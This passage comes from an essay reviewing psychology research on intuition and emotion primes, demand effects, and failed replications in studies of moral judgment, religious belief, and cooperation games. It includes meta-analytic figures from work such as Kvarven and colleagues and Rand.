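The difference in the first column is a d of about 0.8, more than twice the average effect of Capraro and colleagues' primes on instrumental harm. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on guesses about Brad, not participants' own answers. But if playing the part changed people's answers as much as the description changed their guesses, fewer than half of the participants would have to play it to produce the full effect of the primes.

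Rom chose the word "sensitive" over "emotional" because some emotions, such as anger, shouldn't lead anyone to expect a refusal to harm. The primes use the word "emotion", so these numbers may overstate how strongly people associate that word with refusing to harm.

Rom concludes that people "essentially intuit the dual process model of moral judgments". This complicates testing the model with an explicit prime, because the model and people's lay theory predict the same drop in approval.

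Caviola and Capraro acknowledge that their prime didn't specify which emotion to use, and they think participants mostly relied on something like empathy. The omission matters because real emotion can raise approval of harm as well as lower it. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, a review of the field, cites an experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno in which inducing a positive emotion made people more willing to push the man off the footbridge. Caviola and Capraro may be right about empathy, but participants would then have had to choose it themselves, and one likely reason for that choice is their idea of what "emotional" means.

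A lay theory could cover animals too, which seems clear even without a comparable test. Many people would probably guess that an emotional person dotes on dogs and pities animals, and that a rational person puts humans first and sees little reason to prefer a dog to a pig. Answers based on that guess would reproduce all six differences in Caviola and Capraro's table.

### Agreement with time limits and memory tasks

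These researchers all recognized the problem. In the review, Capraro repeated the warning about demand effects and suggested subtler primes. Caviola and Capraro wrote that their technique "does not ensure that people actually think emotionally or deliberatively".

Capraro and colleagues' main defence of explicit primes is that they produce the same results as less explicit manipulations, and some of the studies in Capraro's review support this. Suter and Hertwig found that people made fewer utilitarian judgments when they had 8 seconds to answer than when they had to wait three minutes. They found the same difference when they only told people to answer swiftly or to deliberate thoroughly. This agreement makes it less likely that L and H fully explain the results.

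In other cases, primes and time limits have opposite effects. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. According to Capraro, time pressure generally makes people reject more low offers. But in a study by Hochman, Ayal and Ariely, players asked to follow their gut feelings accepted more unfair offers than players asked to consider the information thoroughly. Although this is a single study of a different kind of decision, it shows that one can't assume a prime works like a time limit without testing both on the same question.

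Similar results may have different causes. Conway and Gawronski compared dilemmas in which harm brings about the best outcome with similar ones in which it doesn't, which let them estimate people's aversion to harm separately from their concern for outcomes. They found that a memory task weakened the concern for outcomes and left the aversion to harm unchanged. An emotion induction is supposed to strengthen the aversion. Both would lower a participant's score on instrumental harm, so researchers couldn't tell from the score alone whether concern for outcomes had weakened or aversion to harm had strengthened.

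A more demanding version of the defence would compare the conditions under which each manipulation works. Trémolière and Bonnefon, for example, found that time pressure and memory tasks reduced utilitarian choices when killing one person would save five, but not when it would save five hundred. If an intuition prime also had no effect when killing one would save five hundred, that would be better evidence of a shared process than effects in the same direction, provided that people's lay theories didn't predict the same limit.

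### The group without a prime

In a supplementary study, Caviola and Capraro included a group that received no instruction. Compared with this group, the reason induction made people favour humans more, and the emotion induction made them favour humans less. Caviola and Capraro mention the result mainly to show that deliberation can increase speciesism, but a reader might also take it as evidence that both primes changed how people think.

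This result shows that both texts had an effect, which Capraro and colleagues' three studies couldn't show. But it provides little evidence about how the texts had that effect. Participants playing an emotional person would move away from their usual answers in one direction and those playing a rational person in the other, leaving participants without an instruction in between. Participants trying to confirm the hypothesis would produce the same pattern.

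The results would have been more informative if an unprimed group had matched the emotion group. If people already answer such questions intuitively, asking them to think intuitively shouldn't change their answers much, but asking them to act emotional still could.

### Self-reported thinking

Caviola and Capraro offer one defence against the demand problem. Among participants who received no instruction, those who said they had thought deliberatively favoured humans more than those who said they had thought emotionally. Because these participants weren't told how to think, neither route H nor the form of L in which people follow an instruction has much bearing on the result.

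People may still apply the lay theory in another way, by inferring how they must have decided from what they chose. In another of Rom's studies, 121 Americans learned only whether Brad had accepted or rejected harm in one dilemma, and then rated how much he had relied on emotion and on logic. On a seven-point scale, they rated his reliance on emotion about 2.9 points lower and his reliance on logic about 3.2 points higher when he had accepted harm than when he had rejected it. People who draw such conclusions about Brad could easily draw them about themselves. For example, someone who chose the chimpanzee might conclude that they must have relied on emotion.

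The question is also rather coarse, since it offers only emotion or deliberation. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, which describes a set of self-report measures for moral decisions, keeps intuition and emotion as separate items because people may see them as different. Neither option fits well for someone who chose the human immediately and without any feeling.

There is a further reason not to treat a correlation with thinking style as support for a manipulation. Ward and King, in *Individual Differences in Reliance on Intuition Predict Harsher Moral Judgments*, measured people's "faith in intuition", their general tendency to trust gut feelings. People who scored high on it were harsher about odd acts that did no obvious harm, such as cleaning with an old flag. Ward and King then tried to change how participants thought, without telling them to rely on intuition or reason:

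- In one study (320 people), some participants considered whether each act involved harm or victims before they judged it, and others did so afterwards.
- In another (236 people), some had to explain their reasons before they gave each rating, and others explained them only after all the ratings.
- In a third (204 students), everyone first judged the acts as fast as possible and later judged them again with no time limit.

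Considering harm first and explaining first both made people less harsh. For explaining, the averages were 3.36 against 3.82 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.27). But neither task weakened the link between faith in intuition and harshness. In the third study, the correlation was 0.29 for both fast and unhurried judgments.

Making everyone deliberate didn't narrow the gap, though it should have if intuitive people were harsher only because they deliberated less. So thinking style and moral judgment can be linked for reasons unrelated to what a manipulation changes. The comparison isn't exact, because faith in intuition is a lasting trait, while Caviola and Capraro's participants described how they had thought on one occasion. But Caviola and Capraro take their correlation to reflect how people typically think.

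The effect of explaining first is close in size to the primes' effects on instrumental harm in Capraro and colleagues' second and third studies, and Ward and King produced it without praising reason. Their method still contains a cue, because asking whether a harmless act harmed anyone hints at the answer. Explaining first also may not have made everyone more reflective. Participants with high faith in intuition were more likely to write that the acts broke moral rules, and Ward and King suspect that these participants used the exercise to defend their first reaction.

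## Which primes held up when the studies were repeated

A primed effect may disappear when other researchers repeat the study, which suggests that the first result was largely chance. It may also recur every time, but for a different reason from the one the original researchers gave. If participants in the emotion group are acting out a stereotype, for example, new participants who know the same stereotype will act it out too. A large preregistered replication can test whether the effect recurs, but testing why it occurs requires a different design.

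Covert primes give participants few clues about what the study is testing, so demand effects are less of a concern, but several of the best-known effects failed to replicate. Explicit primes usually shift answers, but it is unclear why. Much of the replication evidence comes from research on belief in God, where psychologists tested an idea similar to Greene's. They proposed that belief rests on intuition, so analytic thinking should weaken it.

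### Pictures, scrambled sentences and hard-to-read type

*Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief* (Gervais and Norenzayan, 2012) reported four priming experiments. In one, 57 Canadian undergraduates looked at pictures of either *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. The *Thinker* group averaged 41 and the other group 62. Two more experiments used scrambled sentences with words such as "ponder" and "rational", and the last used hard-to-read type for the questions about religion. In all four experiments, the primed group reported less religious belief.

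Gervais and Norenzayan automated all the instructions to reduce demand effects. When they questioned participants afterwards, very few had noticed a connection between the prime and the questions about religion. They also cited evidence that each prime improved performance on reasoning problems. The table compares that evidence with later, larger tests, with all effects given as values of d.

| Prime | Original drop in religious belief | Early gain in reasoning | Gain in reasoning in later tests |
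|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of *The Thinker* | 0.59 (57 people) | 0.86 (40 people) | −0.04 (247 people) |
| Scrambled sentences | 0.44 (93 people) and 0.36 (145 people) | 1.04 (pilot study) | 0.03 (846 people) |
| Hard-to-read type | 0.31 (179 people) | 0.71 (40 people) | −0.01 (7,367 people) |

The original results on belief already gave some reason for caution. Smaller studies found larger effects, and every result was only just significant (p = .03 or .04). Even if the true effects were as large as reported, each of the four studies would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of reaching significance, and the chance of all four doing so would have been about one in ten.

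Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated the *Thinker* experiment with 941 people at three American colleges and online. They used the same pictures, instructions and cover story, and Gervais checked their materials. Religious belief was slightly higher in the *Thinker* group (d = 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.25). Participants also guessed how long a gambler had been rolling dice, an unrelated task with a well-established effect. That effect appeared (d = 0.35), so inattention is unlikely to explain the null result. Sanchez and colleagues excluded only three people for guessing the hypothesis.

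At one of the four sites, a Lutheran university, the pictures seemed to raise belief by 0.38 (p = .02). A team working only there could have published the opposite of the original finding, with nearly three times as many participants as the original study.

A second team also failed to replicate the experiment. In *Analytic atheism revisited*, Gervais and Norenzayan (2018) then wrote that they "no longer have confidence" in the *Thinker* finding. They called the replication record of the other experiments "shaky at best".

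Deppe and colleagues tested whether two of these primes affected political attitudes in *Reflective liberals and intuitive conservatives* (2015), using scrambled sentences in three experiments and *The Thinker* in a fourth. The primes changed neither people's attitudes nor their scores on trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. In three of the experiments, the trick questions came after the political survey, so an effect on reasoning could have worn off. But in the first experiment they came right after the scrambled sentences, and the groups scored about the same.

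The claim about fonts comes from a study of 40 Princeton students. They solved an average of 2.45 out of three trick questions when the type was hard to read and 1.90 when it was normal. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that study with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across all 17 studies, the averages were 1.42 in hard-to-read type and 1.43 in normal type, and only the original study found a significant benefit.

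Meyer and colleagues also found a probable explanation for the original result. The whole difference came from one question, about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read type and only 4 of 20 solved in the normal type. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the original control group had solved it too, the p value would have been .36 and, as Meyer and colleagues point out, nobody would have run the later studies.

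The hard-to-read type slowed people down a little, from about 50 seconds to 53. They may just have needed longer to read the questions, so slower answers alone are poor evidence of more reflection.

Sanchez and colleagues repeated only one of the four religion experiments, and they mention that another team replicated a scrambled-sentence experiment with Turkish undergraduates. The effect of those sentences on belief may therefore be real. But if the sentences don't improve reasoning, the effect is hard to attribute to analytic thinking.

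### How large an effect could be

People who do better on reasoning problems tend to believe in God a little less. Ghasemi and colleagues confirmed this across 19 countries. Their data came from more than 7,000 people, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Reflecting on godly matters … and on cognitive reasoning styles*. They also found evidence against a priming effect, since answering trick questions first didn't lower belief.

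Sanchez and colleagues use the correlation to work out how large a primed effect could plausibly be. A meta-analysis put it at −0.18. Suppose, generously, that all of it exists because analytic thinking reduces belief. Raising analytic thinking by one standard deviation would then lower belief by 0.18 standard deviations. On that assumption:

- To lower belief by the original 0.59, two minutes of looking at a statue would have to raise analytic thinking by more than three standard deviations (0.59 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 3.3).
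- A good prime that raised analytic thinking by half a standard deviation would lower belief by 0.09 (0.5 × 0.18), and researchers would need about 3,900 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that.

Anyone planning a moral judgment study can do the same calculation using the correlation between thinking style and the judgment being studied. The result is only a rough guide, because a brief manipulation may not work the way a lasting trait does. But if a study of 60 people finds an effect several times larger than the calculation allows, chance or some other cause is a more likely explanation than a change in thinking.

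### The recall prime

In 2012, Shenhav, Rand and Greene introduced the recall prime to this debate, and Rand, Greene and Nowak used it to study cooperation. Shenhav, Rand and Greene assigned 373 Mechanical Turk workers to write about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had led to either a good or a bad outcome. Participants whose task favoured intuition over reflection then reported stronger belief in God. The researchers excluded anyone who wrote fewer than eight sentences. One of them later acknowledged that this can undo the random assignment. If one topic is harder to write about at length than another, different kinds of people will drop out of each group.

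FORRT's entry on *Divine intuition*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2020, and classifies it as failed. Saribay, Yilmaz and Körpe had students in Istanbul write about a good outcome of either intuition or careful reasoning. They dropped the original study's two groups that wrote about bad outcomes because a later meta-analysis by Rand had found an effect only for good ones. Among the 858 students who remembered their topic correctly, belief in God averaged 6.68 out of 10 in the intuition group and 6.45 in the reasoning group (d = 0.07, p = .17).

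"Failed" is a slightly harsh description of this result. The difference was in the predicted direction, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.20. The result fits Rand's later estimate of 0.06, from the same kind of test, about as well as it fits zero. But Saribay and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect that small would take 11,678 participants, so the recall prime is of little use for this question even if the effect exists.

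It is also doubtful that the writing task changed how the students thought. The intuition group said they trusted their intuition more than the reasoning group did (d = 0.17), but the reasoning group scored only slightly higher on the trick questions (2.32 against 2.24 out of 3, not significant). Isler and Yilmaz later found no effect on performance either. Someone who has just described how well her instincts served her will probably agree that hunches are worth trusting, whether or not she relies on them. Saribay and colleagues themselves raised the possibility of a demand effect.

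Many of the students, perhaps most, wrote afterwards that the study was about religious belief and the tension between logic and intuition, yet they hardly changed their answers about God. So participants can see what a study is about without producing much of a demand effect, at least when they already know their answer. Nearly half of these students chose 1 or 10 on the belief scale. I wouldn't expect moral judgments to be as resistant to demand effects. Few people have such a settled view on whether it is right to harm one innocent person to help several others, and people could move that answer by a point without feeling dishonest.

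The hypothesis that intuitive thinking increases belief in God may also be wrong. Three studies in *Supernatural belief is not modulated by intuitive thinking style or cognitive inhibition* (2017), including one with pilgrims and one using brain stimulation, found no relationship between thinking style and supernatural belief. In *Reflection increases belief in god through selfquestioning among nonbelievers*, Yilmaz and Isler used time limits with prompts and found that reflection increased belief among nonbelievers, the opposite of the predicted effect. When a prime has no effect on belief, researchers need separate evidence that it changed people's thinking to tell whether the prime was too weak or the hypothesis was false.

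### Replication counts, and the contrast with framing

Other areas of social psychology have this problem too. Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, cites a large 2015 project in which fewer than 25% of the social psychology results replicated. It also notes that traditional meta-analyses ignore publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish only significant results. An average of published priming studies can therefore show an effect even when careful repeats find none.

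Replication counts also need some care, because a reader interested in a particular prime has to check what each replication repeated. FORRT's entry on *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief* lists three replications, two failed and one mixed. The mixed one tested whether the correlation between analytic thinking and belief depends on which of them researchers measure first, and didn't test a prime. The entry also leaves out the successful Turkish study.

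Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that psychologists were wrong to group priming and framing together as evidence that small influences easily sway people. A framing effect is a change in people's answers when researchers describe the same options in different words. In the best-known example, people choose between a safe option and a gamble to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. Most prefer the safe option when told that it will save 200 people, but prefer the gamble when told that 400 will die under the safe option. Framing effects like this have held up, but Knobe concludes that priming effects, such as people making harsher moral judgments at a dirty desk, don't occur.

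Knobe's explanation is that people have several stable intuitions that contradict each other. They think the safe option is right under the first description, that the gamble is right under the second, and that the description shouldn't matter. Each description brings out one of these intuitions.

Some of what researchers call primes do have effects, and Knobe's explanation suggests how explicit primes might work. Many people probably feel both that harming an innocent person is wrong and that helping several people matters more than sparing one. They may take an instruction to rely on emotion as a cue about which of the two feelings to report. The effect would then replicate as reliably as a framing effect does, even though no one had become more intuitive.

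### Why an instruction is a different case

For *The Thinker* to lower belief in God, the picture has to bring thinking to mind, this has to make people reason more carefully, and the reasoning has to weaken their belief, all without their noticing. The later tests suggest that the second step fails. The emotion induction only requires participants to understand the instruction and go along with it, which most people in experiments do.

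The failure of the covert primes therefore gives little reason to doubt that the emotion induction changes answers. With this induction, Capraro and colleagues found lower approval of instrumental harm in all three of their studies. Isler and Yilmaz left pictures, scrambled sentences and hard-to-read type out of their comparison of techniques because they considered them unreliable. They kept the emotion induction, and it increased intuitive wrong answers more than any other technique they compared.

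Some doubt remains about how well these effects replicate. Capraro co-wrote both the instrumental harm studies and the speciesism studies, and when Broncel and colleagues independently tested the speciesism findings, only the one about pets replicated. More replications by other teams would help show how large and general the effects are, though not what causes them.

A researcher who worries about demand effects might reasonably want a subtler prime, as Capraro recommended in his review. Hardly any participants guess what covert primes such as pictures and scrambled sentences are for, but a prime can't test the dual-process account unless it changes how people think. If the emotion induction lowers approval of harm and a picture of *The Thinker* has no effect, the difference doesn't show that the induction worked through demand, because the picture would probably have had no effect even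 if demand played no part.

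## Why the cooperation results depend on one kind of prime

Psychologists and economists have run dozens of experiments on whether people cooperate more when they go by intuition. They used explicit primes, recall primes, time limits and memory tasks in similar games, so we can compare how well these manipulations work. On average, the manipulations raised cooperation slightly, but most of that increase came from six experiments with the emotion induction, the kind of text that Capraro and colleagues later used to study instrumental harm.

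### The claim and the game

According to the social heuristics hypothesis, proposed by the psychologist David Rand and colleagues, people learn to cooperate by habit. In daily life, they mostly deal with others whom they will meet again and who can reward or punish them, so cooperation usually benefits them and becomes their intuitive response. When people deliberate, they work out what benefits them in the situation they are in. In a single anonymous game with strangers, selfishness benefits them most, so deliberation should make them less cooperative.

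The usual test is a one-shot public goods game. Each of four players gets $4 and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The researchers double the pot and split it evenly, so a player who puts in 2 cents gets only 1 cent back. If all four put in everything, each ends up with $8. If three do and the fourth keeps her $4, she ends up with $10 and the others with $6 each.

*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies based on games like this. People who decided faster cooperated more. But fast and slow deciders may differ in many other ways, so in two experiments the researchers told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. They also tried the recall prime.

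In the laboratory version of the time-limit experiment, players under time pressure gave 49.4% of their money and players who had to wait gave 40.8%. With all of the roughly 200 players included, this difference of 8.6 percentage points was not significant (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 19). But Rand, Greene and Nowak had excluded everyone who missed the time limit, including about half the players under pressure. Among the rest, the difference was 15.3 points.

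### Repeating the time-limit experiment in 21 laboratories

In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the laboratory experiment with 3,596 participants in 12 countries. Rand advised on the protocol, and each of the 21 laboratories preregistered its plans. The main analysis compared everyone as randomly assigned, whether or not they followed the instructions (an intention-to-treat analysis). Players assigned to time pressure gave 0.37 points less than players assigned to wait (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). Results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance.

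Bouwmeester and colleagues then dropped the players who had missed the time limits, as the original researchers had done. This removed 66% of the group under time pressure but only 7.5% of the group that had to wait. Among the remaining players, those under time pressure gave 10.4 points more than those who had to wait.

The results from the Danish laboratory show how this can happen:

| Players included | Time pressure | Had to wait | Difference |
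|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53.5% (107 people) | 61.0% (109 people) | −7.5 points |
| Only those who met the time limit | 73.3% (42 people) | 60.0% (100 people) | +13.3 points |

The 65 players who dropped out of the time-pressure group had given about 41% on average. Leaving them out was enough to reverse the result.

Bouwmeester and colleagues think selection is the most straightforward explanation for the 10.4 points. If time pressure made the punctual players more generous, it must also have made the late ones less generous, because the overall difference was zero. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, the late players must then have deliberated even more than the players who were told to wait.

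*Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis of eight studies, found that strongly prosocial people are quick to cooperate, strongly selfish people are quick to keep the money, and people with weaker preferences take longer. Dropping slow players could therefore bias the result in either direction, depending on who takes part.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* describes the project as "partially successful" in replicating the original results, which seems generous when the success depends on the exclusions. In his published response, which the article quotes, Rand granted that the null result raises "important questions" about whether time pressure has a causal effect, but offered further analyses to argue that the difference among players who kept to the time limits was real.

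The instructions changed how long people took to decide, but not how much they gave. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the group under time pressure took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and the group that had to wait took between 22 and 34. Two-thirds of the players under time pressure missed the limit, but most of them didn't ignore it, and many must have missed it by only a few seconds.

Other teams' results are mixed. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative*, designed their study to get more players to answer within the time limit, and found more cooperation under time pressure. They also noted that, of 27 earlier time-limit studies, none of the 12 by groups unaffiliated with the original team had found a positive effect. Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal (2019), in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, found no effect, even among players who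 understood the game.

Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, objected that 10 seconds is enough time to reason, particularly when players can first study the instructions for as long as they like. When the researchers put the time limit on the instruction screen, cooperation fell. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, although players who rush through the instructions may also fail to notice that cooperating helps the group.

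### Six experiments out of 82

By the time of the replication, Rand (2016) had already combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*. In games where cooperating didn't pay, people cooperated 17.3% more when researchers promoted intuition than when they promoted deliberation. That relative increase equals about 6 percentage points, or about 4 with non-compliers included. In games where cooperating could pay, Rand found no significant difference, as the hypothesis predicts.

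Kvarven and colleagues (2020) updated this analysis in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*. They included only one-shot games in which both sides decide at the same time, with real money and no deception, and they kept all the non-compliers. The 82 experiments had about 29,000 participants. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 percentage points (p = .005), about half of Rand's figure with non-compliers included.

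The effects varied widely across experiments, from −9 to 32 points. Chance alone would produce some variation, and the rest, called heterogeneity, comes from differences in the true effects. A common measure, I², estimates the share of variation that comes from these differences, which here was 62%. The true effects had an estimated average of about 2 points and a standard deviation of about 5. The average is therefore of limited use, since promoting intuition would be expected to reduce cooperation in roughly a third of such experiments.

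Kvarven and colleagues compared types of manipulation to look for the source. The effects below are calculated from their regression results, and most of the experiment counts come from their *Supplemental Online Material A*.

| Manipulation | Experiments | Effect on cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion induction | 6 | 15.5 |
| Other inductions | 4 | 3.2 |
| Recall prime | 7 | 1.8 |
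| Memory task | 2 | 1.3 |
| Time limit | 56 | 0.6 |
| Tiring task beforehand (ego depletion) | 7 | 0.4 |

The emotion induction raised cooperation by about 15 points more than time limits did (p < .001). No other type of manipulation differed significantly from time limits, and the effect of time limits didn't differ significantly from zero. Only two experiments used memory tasks, so the estimate for those tasks is very uncertain.

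Excluding the six emotion-induction experiments reduced the average effect to 1 point (p = .076) across the remaining 76 and reduced I² from 62% to 20%. So most of the apparent disagreement in this literature came from pooling emotion induction with other kinds of primes. That leaves much less variation to explain by differences between people and settings, which Rand had suggested change how intuition affects cooperation.

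The preregistered studies alone gave a similar estimate of 0.79 points, also not significant. Kvarven and colleagues calculated that a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point. Most cooperation experiments have had a few hundred, so if the true effect is that small, any significant result from them must be a large overestimate.

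Kvarven and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Researchers randomly assigned people to conditions within each experiment, but the experiments themselves were not randomly assigned to manipulations, so the emotion-induction experiments may differ from the others in more than the prime. Several came from one paper by Levine and colleagues and used a two-player prisoner's dilemma, while most of the time-limit experiments used public goods games. In one of the emotion-induction experiments, players also predicted what an emotional or a rational partner would do before making their own choice. Such differences may explain some of the 15 points, but probably not all of them, because experiments with other manipulations also varied in games, countries and participants without producing anything close to 15 points.

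### A request to be nice

Kvarven and colleagues suspect a demand effect. They suggest that players take a request to use the "heart" as encouragement to be "nice", and a request to use the "brain" as advice to work out their own interests and avoid being gullible. By contrast, a player who has to decide in 10 seconds may guess that the study is about fast and slow decisions, but she can't easily tell whether the researchers expect fast people to be generous or selfish.

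This is plausible because Levine and colleagues found that people were over 37 percentage points more likely to expect cooperation from an emotional player than from a rational one. If about four in ten players acted out this lay theory when they received the induction, that would be enough to produce a 15-point difference.

The main rival explanation is that the emotion induction is the only manipulation strong enough to change how people think. Kvarven and colleagues consider this less plausible, partly because the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason beforehand to expect that only this manipulation would work. This is a weak argument, since a theory of cooperation needn't predict which laboratory techniques are effective. Isler and Yilmaz's comparison of techniques also gives the rival explanation some support, because the emotion induction increased intuitive wrong answers the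 most.

The emotion induction's measured effect on cooperation is about 15 times the average effect of the other manipulations. If cooperation rises in proportion to how intuitively people think, the induction would have to change people's thinking about 15 times as much as the others do. This may be the case if time limits and memory tasks hardly change anyone's thinking. But then defenders of explicit primes can't use those techniques as independent support for the induction, as they have done.

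Another possibility is that the induction works on emotion rather than intuition. Players might attend to their sympathy for the others in the group and become more generous, and they could do this without thinking any faster or less carefully. Time pressure wouldn't have the same effect, because it gives people no reason to feel more sympathy. The induction's effect would then be real, with no need for a demand effect to explain it, but it still wouldn't show that intuition makes people cooperate. Kvarven and colleagues' comparison can't separate this explanation from theirs, because both predict a large effect for the emotion induction and very little for the other manipulations.

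Levine and colleagues found that emotion-primed players cooperated less with partners who had used reason. Sympathy, or something like it, fits this finding better than a plain request to be nice.

### Rand's reply

*Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (Rand, 2019) responded to an early version of Kvarven and colleagues' paper with a meta-analysis of 91 experiments. Like Kvarven and colleagues, Rand kept the non-compliers and found that the emotion induction had a larger effect than the other manipulations, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 3.1 points overall. Without the emotion inductions, the effect was 1.6 points and still significant (p = .009). Rand concluded that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

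The two sides therefore agree on most of the numbers. They disagree about whether the remaining effect is real:

| Analysis | All experiments | Without emotion inductions |
|---|---|---|
| Rand (91 experiments) | 3.1 points (p < .001) | 1.6 points (p = .009) |
| Kvarven and colleagues (82 experiments) | 2.19 points (p = .005) | 1 point (p = .076) |

Rand attributed Kvarven and colleagues' null result to their leaving out sequential games, in which one player moves after the other. Kvarven and colleagues replied by adding those games back in eight ways, always without the emotion inductions. The estimates ranged from 0.92 to 1.82 points, and none was significant, though one 95% confidence interval, from −0.01 to 2.11, barely included zero. These results don't show that the effect is exactly zero, and the difference between p = .009 and p = .076 matters little when the estimates are this close.

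Rand also argued that many experiments show no effect because players don't follow the instructions or don't understand the game. If non-compliance were hiding an effect, effects should be larger in studies with better compliance. Kvarven and colleagues found no clear relationship between compliance and effect size, either across all the manipulations or among time-limit studies alone, though their estimates were imprecise. Bouwmeester and colleagues tested the role of understanding by repeating their analysis with only the players who answered the comprehension questions correctly. Those under time pressure gave 0.64 points less than those who had to wait, so there was still no sign of intuitive cooperation.

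The compliance figures are weak evidence that players followed the emotion induction. Kvarven and colleagues' supplement lists its compliance rate as 100%, but players counted as non-compliant with an induction only if they failed to write something when asked to. The standard emotion text doesn't ask for any writing, so even a player who ignored it would count as compliant.

In the open textbook chapter *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, Horowitz and Michalaki suggest that future studies use a writing task like the recall prime to avoid the exclusions that time limits cause. The supplement gives little reason to expect an improvement. On average, 81% of participants complied with recall primes and 76% with time limits, and the recall prime's effect was nearly as small as that of time limits. The recall prime also brings back the problem of demand, because participants write about how well intuition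 or reason served them.

Horowitz and Michalaki cite a 2022 study by Teoh and Hutcherson for the more specific idea that time pressure may raise generosity mainly when something in the situation draws attention to other people's outcomes. If so, intuition would have no general tendency to favour cooperation, and researchers would have to predict the effect of time pressure separately for each situation.

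### Giving money away

If people take the emotion induction as a request to be nice, it should also make them give more to a stranger or a charity when they get nothing back. In *Altruism, fast and slow*, Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020) pooled 60 experiments on such giving, with 12,574 participants. Promoting intuition had almost no effect (d = −0.015, 95% confidence interval −0.070 to 0.041). The average effect was also close to zero for each type of manipulation: 0.021 for memory tasks, −0.034 for time limits, −0.025 for tiring tasks and 0.012 for primes.

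Fromell and colleagues put all primes in one category, whether they encouraged intuition openly or without participants noticing. The average for primes therefore can't show what the emotion induction does by itself, which makes it weaker evidence against Kvarven and colleagues' interpretation than it first appears. Estimating the induction's effect separately would be a useful test, since a request to be nice has an even more obvious meaning when participants choose only how much to give away.

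An average of zero could also hide opposite effects in different people. An earlier meta-analysis by Rand and colleagues had suggested that intuition makes women, but not men, more generous. Fromell and colleagues used most of the same data, with nearly three times as many participants, and found that intuition had a slightly negative effect on generosity in both sexes, significant only for men. They also ran a new experiment designed to detect conflict between intuition and deliberation, whether a person's intuition was generous or selfish. If the two conflict, choosing between giving and keeping should take willpower and therefore tire people. They found no evidence that it did.

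Capraro has since expanded his review of the field into a meta-analysis (2023 version) covering cooperation, altruism, honesty, reciprocity and moral judgments about harm. He concludes that intuition favours self-preservation: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they might be harmed themselves), and dislike getting less than others. He doesn't list a general tendency to cooperate among the intuitive responses, although much of this research began with that idea.

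### What carries over to moral judgment

Capraro concludes that people intuitively avoid harming others. This conclusion fits the lower approval of instrumental harm that he and his colleagues found with their primes, and the cooperation results don't refute it. Suter and Hertwig's time-pressure result suggests that intuition may matter more for judgments about harm than for contributions to a pot of money.

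The cooperation results show that an average across "intuition manipulations" can depend almost entirely on one explicit prime, emotion induction. Anyone citing such an average for moral judgment, including Capraro's, should check how much of the effect remains when the emotion inductions are left out. They should also not expect a time limit to reproduce an effect found with an emotion induction, or attribute a failure to reproduce it to the time limit alone.

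The effects are similar in size. If scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, as Kvarven and colleagues assume, a rise of 15.5 points is a d of about 0.39. The average effect of Capraro and colleagues' primes on instrumental harm was about 0.36. The similarity could be a coincidence, and it doesn't show what caused the effects. A player who cooperates because she thinks the researchers want it gives up money, or lottery tickets in Levine and colleagues' games, whereas she gives up nothing by moving one point down a scale about harming an innocent person. If demand can change choices with money at stake, it could presumably change moral ratings at least as easily.

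Kvarven and colleagues' explanation, that participants hear "rely on emotion" as "be nice," fits the moral judgment results less well. Participants who heard the prime that way should reject harming an innocent person, but they should also agree more strongly that people ought to donate a kidney or care equally about everyone. Capraro and colleagues found no such rise in impartial beneficence. Demand could explain their results only if participants had a lay theory that relying on emotion means refusing to harm people but not helping strangers.

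## How much answers shift when participants know the hypothesis

Kvarven and colleagues suspected that players took the emotion induction as a request to be nice, but their data couldn't show how much people will change their answers to suit a researcher. Other researchers have measured this by telling a random group of participants what result they expect, telling the others either nothing or that they expect the opposite, and comparing the answers. Participants aren't told how to think, so any difference comes mainly from them trying to help the researchers (the part of a primed effect called H earlier) or thwart them.

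Answers typically shift by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which is at most about half the average effect of Capraro and colleagues' primes on instrumental harm. But the shift varies a lot between studies, and it can be much larger when researchers ask participants for a particular result than when they only mention one.

### The average, and what to expect in a single study

Coles, Wyatt and Frank (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, pooled 252 effects from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the stated hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31).

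The true demand effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall between −0.46 and 0.89. Someone judging a single study needs this prediction interval, because the confidence interval only measures how precisely we know the average. The prediction interval is wide because the true effects vary, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them. The combined standard deviation is about 0.33 (√(0.28² + 0.18²)), and the interval extends roughly twice that on either side of the average effect of 0.21.

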